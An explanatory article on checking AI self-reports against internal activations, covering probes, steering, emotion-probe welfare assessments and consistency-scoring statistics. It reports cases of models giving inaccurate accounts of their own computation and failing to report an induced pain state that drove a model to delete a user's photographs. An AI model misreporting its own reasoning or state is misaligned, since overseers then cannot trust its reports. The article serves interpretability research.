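# Checking whether an AI system's report of its internal state matches its computation, using learned consistency relations

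## What a self-report is and what it can be checked against

A self-report is a statement an AI system makes about how it reached an answer, what it prefers, or what state it is in. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, readily produce such statements, and people who assess the safety or welfare of these systems increasingly rely on them. Unlike human introspective reports, these statements can be checked against the computation behind them, because anyone who runs a model can record the intermediate numbers from which it computes its text and compare the statement with them.

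In one documented case, a model's self-report did not match its computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses what amounts to a memorised addition table for last digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together the pathways yield 95. The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. When the researchers traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same two pathways.

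Training may explain why a model's account of how it does arithmetic can differ from its computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but it has to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such hints.

Lindsey and colleagues based this finding on a stand-in for the model, in which they had replaced some components with more readable ones called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They treat what they see in the stand-in as a hypothesis about the original model, and test it by changing the original and watching the output. In one test, the model had to supply the year 1995 in a journal citation. When they swapped the "6 plus 9" features for "9 plus 9" features, the year became 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does. They warn that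 the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures a small part of what happens in the model. Claude's computation could therefore include a carry that they didn't find, but the pathways they did find are not the ones in the model's explanation.

The phrase "what the model was thinking" conflates three things here. The report is the sentence about carrying. The internal state is the set of numbers the model held at the equals sign, including a pattern for "the sum is near 92". The computation is the series of steps that led from 36 and 59 to 95. A report can match the state and still misdescribe the computation. For example, "I had a rough estimate of about 92" would have been true of the state, whether or not the model used that estimate to answer.

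### The measuring tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which does one round of arithmetic. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one token position. For example, the network has one activation at the equals sign of "36+59=" after any given layer, and a pattern in that activation represents "the sum is near 92".

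The layers share a running total, which consists of the token's starting numbers plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied the stream in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 26 layers. By layer 5 they could recover the two numbers to be added, but they could recover the sum with high accuracy only in the deeper layers.

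Sun and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that each predict one property from a model's activations. They recorded the residual stream at the equals sign for 800 three-digit additions and trained probes to predict the first digit of the answer the model was about to give. They trained on 70 per cent of the problems and tested on the remaining 30 per cent, which were held out from training so that memorised examples could not inflate the score. The better probes reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last few layers. Other probes, trained to predict the first digit of the *correct* sum, scored above 90 per cent, although the model had answered half of the problems wrongly.

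Plain accuracy is misleading when one kind of case is rare. If 95 of 100 self-reports are true and 5 are false, a judge that passes every report is 95 per cent accurate but catches none of the false ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true reports classified correctly and the share of false reports classified correctly. For this judge the shares are 1 and 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance.

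Steering changes a model's activations while it runs by adding a chosen vector, or list of numbers, to them. The model's learned weights stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completes with "Austin". When they replaced the pattern for Texas with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the Texas pattern to find the capital.

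A probe alone cannot support that kind of conclusion. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to recover the carries of multi-digit sums from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then tried to flip a carry from 0 to 1, or back, in problems where the flip should change exactly one digit of the answer. One technique learned which part of the activation to exchange between two problems. On 64 held-out pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases at the earliest training stage and 12.5 per cent at the last. Exchanging the activations at the eight tokens just before the calculation never produced it. Dalton allows that the interventions may have been too crude or aimed at the wrong place, but they did not show that the model used the carries to add. A probe that found a carry inside Claude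 would therefore not, on its own, show that the schoolbook explanation was correct.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. To save compute, researchers can freeze the original weights and train a small adapter beside them. The adapter is usually "low-rank", which means it can change the model along only a few directions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses such adapters to teach Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of invented characters. "Gregor Samsa", for instance, chooses between washing machines by weighing noise, price and three other attributes. The training data contain his choices but don't state how much weight he gives each attribute.

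Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used all of these tools in one experiment and found a second mismatch. Earlier researchers had identified a direction in the residual stream that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. Ferrara added this direction to three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Yet a probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98 to 100 per cent. When offered a choice between deleting the user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction, against 16 to 29 per cent under the sadness direction. In the two smaller models, an adapter trained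 on 80 tasks learned to report the state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. The experiment does not test whether these models have anything resembling felt pain, but it shows that a model can fail to report a state that a probe can detect and that affects its behaviour.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A self-report can be right for the wrong reason. Atkinson and colleagues therefore ask two things of it. It should be accurate, meaning that it agrees with what the system does or represents. It should also be grounded, meaning that the state or process it describes is what causes it. (They call the first property "faithfulness", a word that other researchers keep for something narrower: whether a written chain of reasoning states what in fact led to the answer.)

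Jack Lindsey's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives a simple example of how a self-report can be accurate without being grounded in the model's internal state. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may say this because its developers trained it to, in which case it would say the same if its architecture were different. A grounded description would have changed if the internal state had been different. Lindsey tested for grounding by planting a known concept in a model's activations and then asking the model about it, a method called concept injection.

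A model's report of a preference can also be accurate without being caused by that preference. Suppose a model reports that it favours quiet washing machines, and it does choose them. The preference may have produced the report. Or the model may have learned from its training text that most people like quiet machines, and would have given the same report whatever it chose. Atkinson and colleagues drew their characters' weights at random to rule out this second explanation. They acknowledge that some of their accurate models may still be what they call correct confabulators, which report the right weights through a mechanism unconnected to the choices.

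Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. A thermometer that always reads three degrees high responds to the temperature and is wrong every time.

### Why behaviour often cannot settle the matter

When a self-report is about choices that are easy to repeat, it can be checked against behaviour without looking inside the model. Atkinson and colleagues inferred each character's weights from 16 of the model's choices, asked the model 24 times to state the weights, and correlated the two. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the inferred weights and the intended ones. But the weights it stated correlated with the inferred ones at only about 0.25. Later in training, its reports became more accurate, and this correlation rose to 0.83.

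Many claims cannot be checked by observing the model's behaviour. A model may describe what it would do in a situation too rare for anyone to observe enough instances, or the behaviour may be too long and complicated for a person to judge. Claims about purely internal reasoning are the hardest to check. One example is the model's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That method and the two pathways the model used both give 95, so someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

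Behaviour is even weaker evidence that a report is grounded, because a model's confabulated reports, if correct, match its behaviour as well as grounded reports would. Language models are also unusually able to confabulate because they train on vast amounts of human writing, including first-person accounts. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that their apparent self-reports cannot be taken at face value because the models can mimic such writing.

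### Why the rule of agreement has to be learned

The check then has to use internal measurements, and it needs a rule for when a measurement agrees with a report. For a few questions, the rule is simply that two numbers must be equal. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) trains models to answer questions such as which expert the router at layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The correct answer is a number that software can log and compare with the report. In one of the paper's models, a guess would be right one time in 256.

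No log has an entry for "I carried the 1" or "nothing has changed", so a self-report like these has to be compared with the thousands of numbers that make up an activation. Many different sentences can be true of the same activation. At the equals sign of "36+59=", one could truthfully say that the sum is near 92, that it ends in 5, or that the second number ends in 9. The same sentence can also be true of many activations. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in bare sums, in a table of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, so "I am adding a 6 to a 9" fits all of these, even though the activations have little else in common.

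The individual numbers also have no meanings that someone could look up. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically with different numbers throughout. Guessing how the model encodes information is risky too. The most obvious probe that Sun and colleagues tried, which assumes that digits lie in order along a straight line, failed at every layer, while a probe that assumed a circle did as well as far more flexible ones. Anthropic reports that tracing the computation by hand, as with 36 + 59, takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words and often yields nothing.

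What researchers can do is collect examples. They treat the report and the activation as two views of one underlying fact, and train a model on pairs of views that belong together and pairs that do not. It learns the consistency relation, the rule by which the views go together, without anyone having written it down, and gives each new pair a consistency score, high when the two fit. A full check takes these steps:

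1. Choose a claim specific enough to be false, an internal measurement that bears on it, and the moment at which to take the measurement.
2. Train a model on matched and mismatched pairs, and test it on false reports that differ from true ones in a single detail.
3. Where such pairs are scarce, translate the activation into text and back and see how much survives, or train a detector on explanations that people have already labelled.
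4. Repeat the test with a judge that sees only the words, to find out how much of the score comes from the visible text.
5. Intervene on the model to test whether the report and the behaviour have the same cause.
6. Set a threshold for the alarm, and work out how often an alarm would be right.

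## Choosing the claim, the internal measurement and the moment to take it

Suppose someone interrupts a conversation to ask a language model to rate its happiness from 0 to 9, and the model answers 7. To check that answer against the model's activations, a researcher has to decide what would make it false, which measurement to treat as the truth, and at which token to take that measurement. Researchers can easily make the last decision without noticing, by reading the activation where the model gives its answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that ratings look nearly seven times as informative when the activation is read there as when it is read just before the question.

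### A claim that could be false

A researcher can test whether, across many ratings, the model gives higher happiness ratings when the probe's score is higher. A single happiness rating of 7 is almost impossible to refute, because nobody has defined how much happiness a 7 stands for and the probe's score has no natural unit either.

Loosely worded statements are harder to test than numbers. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports the model's answer to a question about uncertainty over its own nature. The model described "something that functions like resistance. Not distress exactly". A second language model, acting as judge, gave the response 1.2 out of 10 for emotional expression because it found curiosity and no distress. Yet probes for concepts related to depression read two standard deviations above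 their average, which is unusually high. It is unclear whether the model's report and the probes disagree, because the model mentions distress and only partly denies it.

The next step is to choose the internal measurement. For some claims the truth is known directly, as with Geiping's router logs and the pain states that Ferrara induced. For a mood that arises by itself in conversation, the best measurement is usually a probe. The probe has to be independent of the report, because a probe trained to predict the model's happiness ratings would match them even if the ratings had nothing to do with happiness.

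Even a rating that rises and falls with an independent probe may mislead, because a model might pick up the mood of the conversation and report it as its own. A trustworthy report should meet four requirements, each with its own test:

1. The report moves with the measurement. Record both on many occasions and check that they rise and fall together.
2. The report tracks its own state more than other states. Measure several states at once, and check that happiness ratings follow the happiness probe more closely than the probes for interest or focus.
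3. The report concerns the system and not just anyone. Ask the same question about somebody else in the conversation, and check that the answers come apart.
4. The report changes when someone changes the state. Steer the model towards the state and away from it, and check that the report follows, and that random directions of the same strength move it less.

### Four moods in eight models

Martorell and Bianchi ran versions of all four tests on eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models had between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a human user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, such as repairing a tap. The other forty, such as another rejected job application or a working day in a noisy café, were meant to bring out particular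 moods.

After every reply, they copied the conversation. In the copy, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was at that moment, answering only with a number from 0 to 9. The original conversation continued without the question, so the question could not influence later turns.

They did not simply take the digit the model wrote. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and they used these probabilities to calculate an average digit:

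rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

In one conversation about moving house, for example, a Llama model wrote 5, but this formula gave a rating of 5.29. The most likely digit barely changed from turn to turn, but the average retains small differences. The average also correlated better with the probes for three of the four moods, so using it makes the test more favourable to the ratings.

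To build the happiness probe, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once after being told to be happy and once after being told to be sad. They averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. The result is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. They divided each number in it by how much that number varied among answers in the same mood. Without this step, the Gemma probes failed at many layers, because one entry in Gemma's activations varies so much that it outweighs the rest. The probe's score for a new activation is the dot product of that activation and the scaled direction, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The other probes contrast bored with interested, distracted with focused, and planning with impulsive.

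Each probe reads from the layer where it best separated 40 held-out texts, each written in one of two moods. At those layers, the two groups of texts were between 1.54 and 6.29 standard deviations apart.

If a rating and a probe disagree, the probe may be wrong, so Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes in two ways that do not involve ratings. First, they steered each model along a probe's direction and then against it, and asked a judge model which of the two responses was, for example, happier. The judge picked the right one 63 to 97 per cent of the time, with a median of 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Second, they told the models to respond "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, deleted the instruction, and ran the probe on the response. The score was higher for the happy response, or the equivalent for another mood, in all 32 combinations of model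 and mood, and significantly higher in 31.

These checks support the probes but don't establish what the probes measure. The probes may be responding to the emotion a reply expresses rather than to a state separate from the words. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this but argue that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't track even the emotion in the model's last reply.

### Before and after the question

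Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose, while the probe scores for the same moods fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. Impulsivity was the only mood for which both rose.

Martorell and Bianchi also compared the two measures after allowing for drift, because measures can drift apart over a conversation and still agree from one moment to the next. They read each probe at several places. The table gives the association between rating and probe, which is the number of standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one standard deviation. Each range covers the four moods, averaged over the eight models.

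| Where the probe is read | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Start of the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Average over that whole reply | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Start of the next ordinary reply, with no question asked | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Start of the answer to a question about the reply's length | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The rating is clearly linked to the probe only at the point where the model is about to produce the rating. Before the question, the link was positive and statistically significant in 13 of the 32 combinations. In those 13, the probe explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variance, meaning the share of the variation in the ratings that one could predict from the probe. After the question, the link was significant in 19 combinations, and in those the probe explained an average of 13.6 per cent. Both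 averages overstate the link across all 32 combinations, because they leave out those with no reliable link.

The probe reading before the question is an average over many tokens, while the reading at the start of the answer comes from a single token. The comparison with the next ordinary reply shows that the question, rather than this difference in tokens, explains the different results. The start of that reply is the same kind of single token, and the probe reading there had almost no relation to the rating.

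The question also changed the probe's reading. The score at the start of the answer differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the score at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about how long the last reply had been moved the scores by the same amount, so the shift is unlikely to come from asking about feelings in particular, although Martorell and Bianchi cite psychological studies in which reporting an emotion altered people's emotional response. Both questions had to be answered with a bare number, and the activation at the start of a response contains information about the response to come, so part of the shift may reflect that a lone digit is about to follow instead of a sentence.

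The rating question changed the order of the probe scores, which is more damaging than a constant shift that a researcher could subtract. Scores at the starts of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, so a conversation that scored high at one turn tended to score high at the next. Between the start of the answer to the rating question and the start of the next ordinary reply, the median correlation was 0.12. The score after the question therefore gives little idea of what the score would have been without the question.

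People who ask a model for its mood usually want to know how it was during the conversation, so a state that arises when they ask is of little use to them. This counts against using the later probe score, even though the models were asked how happy they were "right now" and, by the time they answer, "now" is after the question. The ratings do moderately well against the later score, but that score is less independent of them than it looks. The model computes the rating from the same activation that the probe reads, so the probe may be picking up the number the model is about to give, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge.

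### Why steering does not rescue the rating

The ratings performed best in tests where the researchers changed the model's state. In 40 conversations per model, Martorell and Bianchi asked for a rating while steering the model along the matching probe's direction, once towards the mood and once away from it. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. The gap between the two ratings averaged 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the mood. The models therefore use information along these directions when they choose a rating, rather than only following a fixed script.

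A rating can measure how happy the last reply was only if the happiness in that reply persists until the model answers and the model uses it in choosing the number. Steering tests only the second condition, because the added vector is present when the model answers. The drop in correlation from 0.50 to 0.12 suggests that the first condition is less likely to hold. The ratings may therefore respond correctly to steering and still be useless for measuring the earlier mood.

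A model can also access its earlier state by drawing on the activations of earlier tokens while it answers. Martorell and Bianchi looked for signs that the models did this and found no strong evidence. If the models had, their ratings should have followed the reading taken before the question much more closely.

The steering result is also weaker than it appears from the count of 25 out of 32. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers repeated the test by steering at the same strength along 20 random directions. Steering along the matching probe moved the rating more than every random direction did in only four of the eight cases.

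### Whose state, and which one?

If a happiness rating measures happiness, it should follow the happiness probe more closely than it follows the other three probes. In Martorell and Bianchi's data, even with the favourable reading after the question, the matching probe had the strongest link in only 9 of 32 combinations. Picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 8B, the happiness rating rose by 0.77 for each standard deviation increase in the interest probe, but by only 0.10 for the same increase in the happiness probe. The match was not pure chance, because the matching probes had even less advantage over the others when the researchers shuffled which probe belonged to which rating. The happiness rating matched its own probe more often than the other mood ratings did, with the happiness probe strongest in five of the eight models.

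The probes' directions differ considerably, so the probes are probably not all measuring the same thing, and it matters which one relates most strongly to a rating. The similarity between two directions explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how ratings related to the other moods' probes. The ratings resemble one another more than the probe scores do: at the same turn, ratings of different moods correlated at 0.23 on average, while the probe scores before the question correlated at −0.10. The models may have given something like an overall mark, whatever mood the question named.

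Martorell and Bianchi also asked each model how happy the user seemed, and likewise for the other moods. The models' ratings of themselves were associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44), which is the model itself in the third person. For focus, the association with the user's rating was stronger. Some overlap is reasonable, because a reply to a cheerful person is often cheerful, and Anthropic reports that its earlier models sometimes mirrored users' distress. Conversations in which the user is miserable and the model's replies are upbeat would better test whether the model is rating itself or the user.

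Steering alone cannot show whose state a model is reporting. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about being in two meaningless "zones", such as K7 and M2. They then ran the same text through each model again, adding a positive or negative direction to its activations during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would choose. In five of seven models, the choice reliably followed the direction, although the text was identical. But the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the models treat the induced state as a property of the zone rather than a record of how they themselves felt there. If such a model reported "I felt good in K7", steering would change the report even though it was not about the model in particular.

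Larger models might do better, but the evidence is mixed. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models gave more distinct ratings for themselves and the user, and asking the question shifted their probe scores a little less. But in neither family were their ratings more strongly linked to the mood before the question, and the ratings were no more specific to the mood they were meant to describe. These trends come from only seven models, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Martorell and Bianchi also used a single wording for each mood and did not let the models reason before answering, so the results could differ for a frontier model that reasons first.

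### Emotion probes in Anthropic's welfare assessments

Anthropic has been comparing self-reports with probes in commercial models. Its system cards include a welfare assessment of how a model would be faring if it had experiences or interests that matter morally. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026, another Claude model interviewed Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview rated its feelings about that aspect on a 7-point scale. The ratings were mildly negative in 43.2 per cent of cases, neutral in 20.9 per cent and mildly positive in 33.8 per cent.

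Anthropic wanted to find out whether Mythos Preview represented more negative emotion than it expressed. It built emotion probes from activations recorded while the model read made-up stories whose characters felt a given emotion. It then asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances and compared the probe readings with the emotion that a judge model identified in the written responses. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. In some responses, the model did represent more negative emotion than it expressed. Most of these described an emotion without expressing it, like the remark about resistance.

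This comparison does not test the ratings, because it compares the probes with the tone of the responses. Some agreement was also to be expected. Anthropic had already found that a probe's reading just before a response helps predict the response's emotional content, so the reading will tend to agree with a judgment of the response's tone.

The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, directly compares the model's self-reports with internal measurements. Anthropic ran about 40 interviews on each of 41 questions, and Mythos 5 rated its feelings at 4.51 on average, where 4 is neutral. For each interview, researchers read 57 emotion probes at the start of the turn in which the model gave its rating. The strongest correlations between probe readings and ratings were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, including 0.40 for the "refreshed" probe and −0.37 for the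 "exasperated" probe. Anthropic also examined the interviews where ratings and probes disagreed most, and found no clear pattern and no case where the model seemed to be suppressing a state.

These correlations are evidence that the ratings have some connection to what the model represents as it gives them. Pleasant emotions also go with higher ratings, as expected. But even the best of the 57 probes, with a correlation of 0.40, accounts for only about 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the variation in how the ratings rank. That is close to the 13.6 per cent in *Don't Ask*, and Anthropic took its reading at the corresponding point, after the request for a rating. In the small models, the link almost vanished when the researchers read the probe earlier. The published correlations don't show whether the same would happen in Mythos 5.

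It is also unclear whose emotion the probes are reading. Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview card that its probes respond to an emotion in any character the text concerns, including the assistant, the user or someone in a story. They also reflect the immediate context more than any lasting mood. A sympathetic interviewer could raise both the "refreshed" reading and the rating even if neither reflects how the model fares. In the June tests, adding a sentence that introduced the question as part of an interview by Anthropic's model welfare team made the probe readings more positive. Rewording does not always change the readings much. When Anthropic gave 90 of its April questions a more positive slant, the sadness reading just before the response fell by 0.007, compared with a gap of 0.043 between those questions and messages from distressed users.

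On average, the June ratings and probe readings were similar. The ratings were slightly positive, and the probes showed more joy and less sadness than on messages from distressed users. Agreement between averages is a much weaker test than agreement case by case, since two thermometers can have the same average over a year and still give different readings every day. Even close agreement in every case would not show that the model feels anything, and Anthropic does not treat the probe readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

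Agreement would mean even less if developers began to train models towards it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, warns that relying on self-reports and emotion readings risks optimising those measures themselves. Training already seems to affect the ratings. They rose sharply with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended values was a large part of training, although Anthropic has not shown that this caused the rise.

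The welfare chapters of Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 have sections on interviews but none devoted to emotion probes. In both assessments, the concern the model raised most often was that its self-reports might be unreliable. Researchers could build a better check with few new tools by reading the same probes over the model's answers earlier in the interview, before anyone asks for a rating, and by asking the model to rate the interviewer's mood as well as its own.

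## Learning what agreement looks like from pairs of observations

Correlating a happiness rating with a happiness probe requires assuming that one rises when the other does. Researchers have no such assumption for a sentence such as "I carried the 1", so they train a model on pairs of a report and an activation from the same moment. The model learns which reports usually accompany which activations. The reports in the training pairs must usually be true for the model to learn which reports are true.

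Researchers developed these methods for other kinds of data. *SCoNE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social media user who lists sport as an interest but mostly takes part in unrelated communities. Both the interest and the communities are common, so a program that checks each record separately would find nothing unusual. It would have to compare the two records to notice the user. A false self-report can escape notice in the same way, because the sentence and the activation may each be ordinary.

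### Predicting one view from the other

The simplest method is to train a model f on matched pairs so that it predicts one view, y, from the other, x. For a new pair, the researcher measures how far the prediction misses:

error = ‖y − f(x)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted numbers. A small error means that the two views fit.

Suppose that x is a model's mood rating and y is a probe score. Suppose also that both follow a bell curve and that a researcher has rescaled each to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes them standard normal. If their correlation is ρ, the best prediction of y is ρx, and the predictions miss by a typical amount of √(1 − ρ²). The number of standard deviations between a pair and its prediction is therefore

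z = (y − ρx) / √(1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, a rating of 1.5 predicts a probe score of 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A score of 1.2 is close to that prediction, but a score of −1.0 is 2.35 below it, or 5.4 standard deviations. Yet neither the rating of 1.5 nor the score of −1.0 is unusual on its own, since about 13 per cent of ratings are further than 1.5 from their average and about 32 per cent of probe scores are further than 1.0 from theirs.

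Predicting activations from reports works less well when one report, such as "I am adding a 6 to a 9", fits many different activations. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of all those activations, which may not resemble any of them. True reports then have large errors too, so a false one may not stand out.

### Asking whether a pair needs two causes

Another method treats both views as products of one hidden cause, and asks whether a given pair is easier to explain with two. Iwata and Yamada (2014), in *Multi-view Anomaly Detection via Probabilistic Latent Variable Models*, represent the cause as a short list of numbers, z. For each view d, the model learns a table of weights, W_d, that turns the cause into the observed measurements:

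x_d = W_d z + noise

If an item's views belong together, a single cause z can produce all of them; otherwise, at least one view needs its own z. The program alternates between guessing which views share a cause, given the current weights, and adjusting the weights to fit those guesses. An item's anomaly score is the fraction of guesses in which its views needed more than one cause.

Iwata and Yamada tested this on 11 standard datasets. They split the measurements for each item at random into two views, then created mismatches by swapping one view between pairs of items. Swapping leaves each view's distribution unchanged, so a program can find the mismatches only by comparing views. Their method found the mismatches more reliably than four alternatives on eight datasets.

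They also checked that the two-cause method ignores items that are merely extreme. They generated items whose hidden cause was unusually far from average but the same for both views, then measured how often such an item got a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. A standard outlier detector scored 0.860 and the two-cause method 0.117, so the two-cause method usually rated the extreme items as more normal than the ordinary ones. This is useful for checking self-reports, because a model that correctly describes its own very unusual state should pass.

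In another test, each item was a film, and the two views were its genre and the list of users who had rated it. *The Full Monty*, classed as a comedy, had an anomaly score of 0.98 because fans of comedy, romance and action films had all rated it. *Star Trek VI*, which appealed to its genre's usual audience, scored 0.04.

The method assumes that each view is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers plus noise. This simplification is reasonable for many tables of measurements, but it is unlikely to describe how a sentence relates to an activation.

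### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

A classifier can learn a relation of almost any shape. The researcher gives it matched pairs, labelled 1, and pairs made by shuffling one of the views, labelled 0. It learns to estimate the probability that a pair is real, as described in *Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation* (2020). This method needs no examples of false reports. If 1,000 reports are in one column and their activations in another, shuffling the second column gives 1,000 pairs in which the report is unrelated to the activation.

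With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the result has an exact meaning. Write p(x,y) for how often report x and activation y occur together in matched pairs. Once the researcher has shuffled one column, the two occur together only by chance, with frequency p(x)p(y). Suppose that the training set contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, and that the classifier gives the pair (x,y) a probability D of being real. The standard training penalty is −log D for each real pair and −log(1 − D) for each shuffled one. The pair (x,y) therefore contributes, in proportion to how often it occurs,

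−p(x,y) log D − p(x)p(y) log(1 − D)

To find the D that makes this smallest, set its derivative with respect to D to zero:

−p(x,y)/D + p(x)p(y)/(1 − D) = 0

Rearranging gives

D / (1 − D) = p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))

The left side is the odds that the pair is real. Its logarithm is the ideal consistency score:

score = log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information. It is zero when a report and an activation occur together as often as they would by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when less often. Some shuffled pairs will match by accident, but this isn't a problem because the formula compares how often a combination occurs in the original and shuffled sets.

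The score also equals log p(y|x) − log p(y), where p(y|x) is how often y occurs when the report is x. The first term resembles a prediction error. The second corrects for how rare y is in general, so a report scores higher for matching a rare activation than for matching a common one.

A classifier approximates the ideal score only for the kinds of pair it was trained on. *Beyond Normal* (2023) compared a learned score, trained in a closely related way on 5,000 pairs, with the known correct values. The learned score agreed well with these values for bell-shaped data where there were data points, but it was wrong for data with very frequent extreme values. The method is still in use. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) scores how well a text matches a reference text by contrasting pairs from the same task with pairs from different tasks.

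A related approach learns only a similarity score, without a probabilistic meaning. In *Deep Structured Cross-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019), one network turns each picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for text labels. The similarity F is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. A matched pair adds 1 − F to the training penalty, and a mismatched pair adds max(0, F − γ), which is zero once F is below a margin γ. Training therefore raises the similarity between a picture of a 3 and the word "three" and lowers the picture's similarity to "seven". A pair counts as an anomaly if its similarity is below a threshold, which the researcher has to choose separately.

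### A weak relation gives a weak check

For two standard normal views, the ideal score works out as

score = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − z²/2 + y²/2

where ln is the natural logarithm and z is again the distance from the prediction in standard deviations. For the pair (1.5, −1.0) at a correlation of 0.9, the terms are 0.83, −14.53 and 0.50, which add up to −13.2. The pair is about 540,000 times rarer among matched pairs than among shuffled ones. No classifier could learn that figure from a few thousand examples, but it could learn that such pairs hardly ever match.

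The table shows how the result depends on the correlation.

| Pair (rating, probe) | Distance from prediction, ρ = 0.9 | Score, ρ = 0.9 | Distance from prediction, ρ = 0.3 | Score, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.2) | 0.3 | +1.5 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| (1.5, −1.0) | 5.4 | −13.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| (3.5, 3.2) | 0.1 | +5.9 | 2.3 | +2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the pair (1.5, −1.0) is only 1.5 standard deviations from its prediction and scores −0.6. It is about half as common among matched pairs as among shuffled ones, which is far too small a difference to call a report false. A pair can also have a large prediction error and still score high. At the same correlation, the pair (3.5, 3.2) is 2.3 standard deviations from its prediction, which looks suspicious, but it scores +2.6 because two values that extreme would almost never be paired by chance.

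The same pattern holds on average over many pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, matched pairs average +0.83 and shuffled pairs −3.43. At 0.3, the averages are +0.05 and −0.05, and the two groups overlap almost completely. With thousands of pairs, a researcher could still show that ratings and probe scores are related, but could tell very little about whether any one rating matches its probe score.

These are the scores of a perfect classifier, so better measurements would improve them, but a larger network or more training data would not. This matters for mood ratings, where the strongest correlation that Anthropic found for Mythos 5 was 0.4. At that correlation, the pair (1.5, −1.0) would score only −0.9 if both views were bell-shaped.

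### Finding pasted regions in photographs

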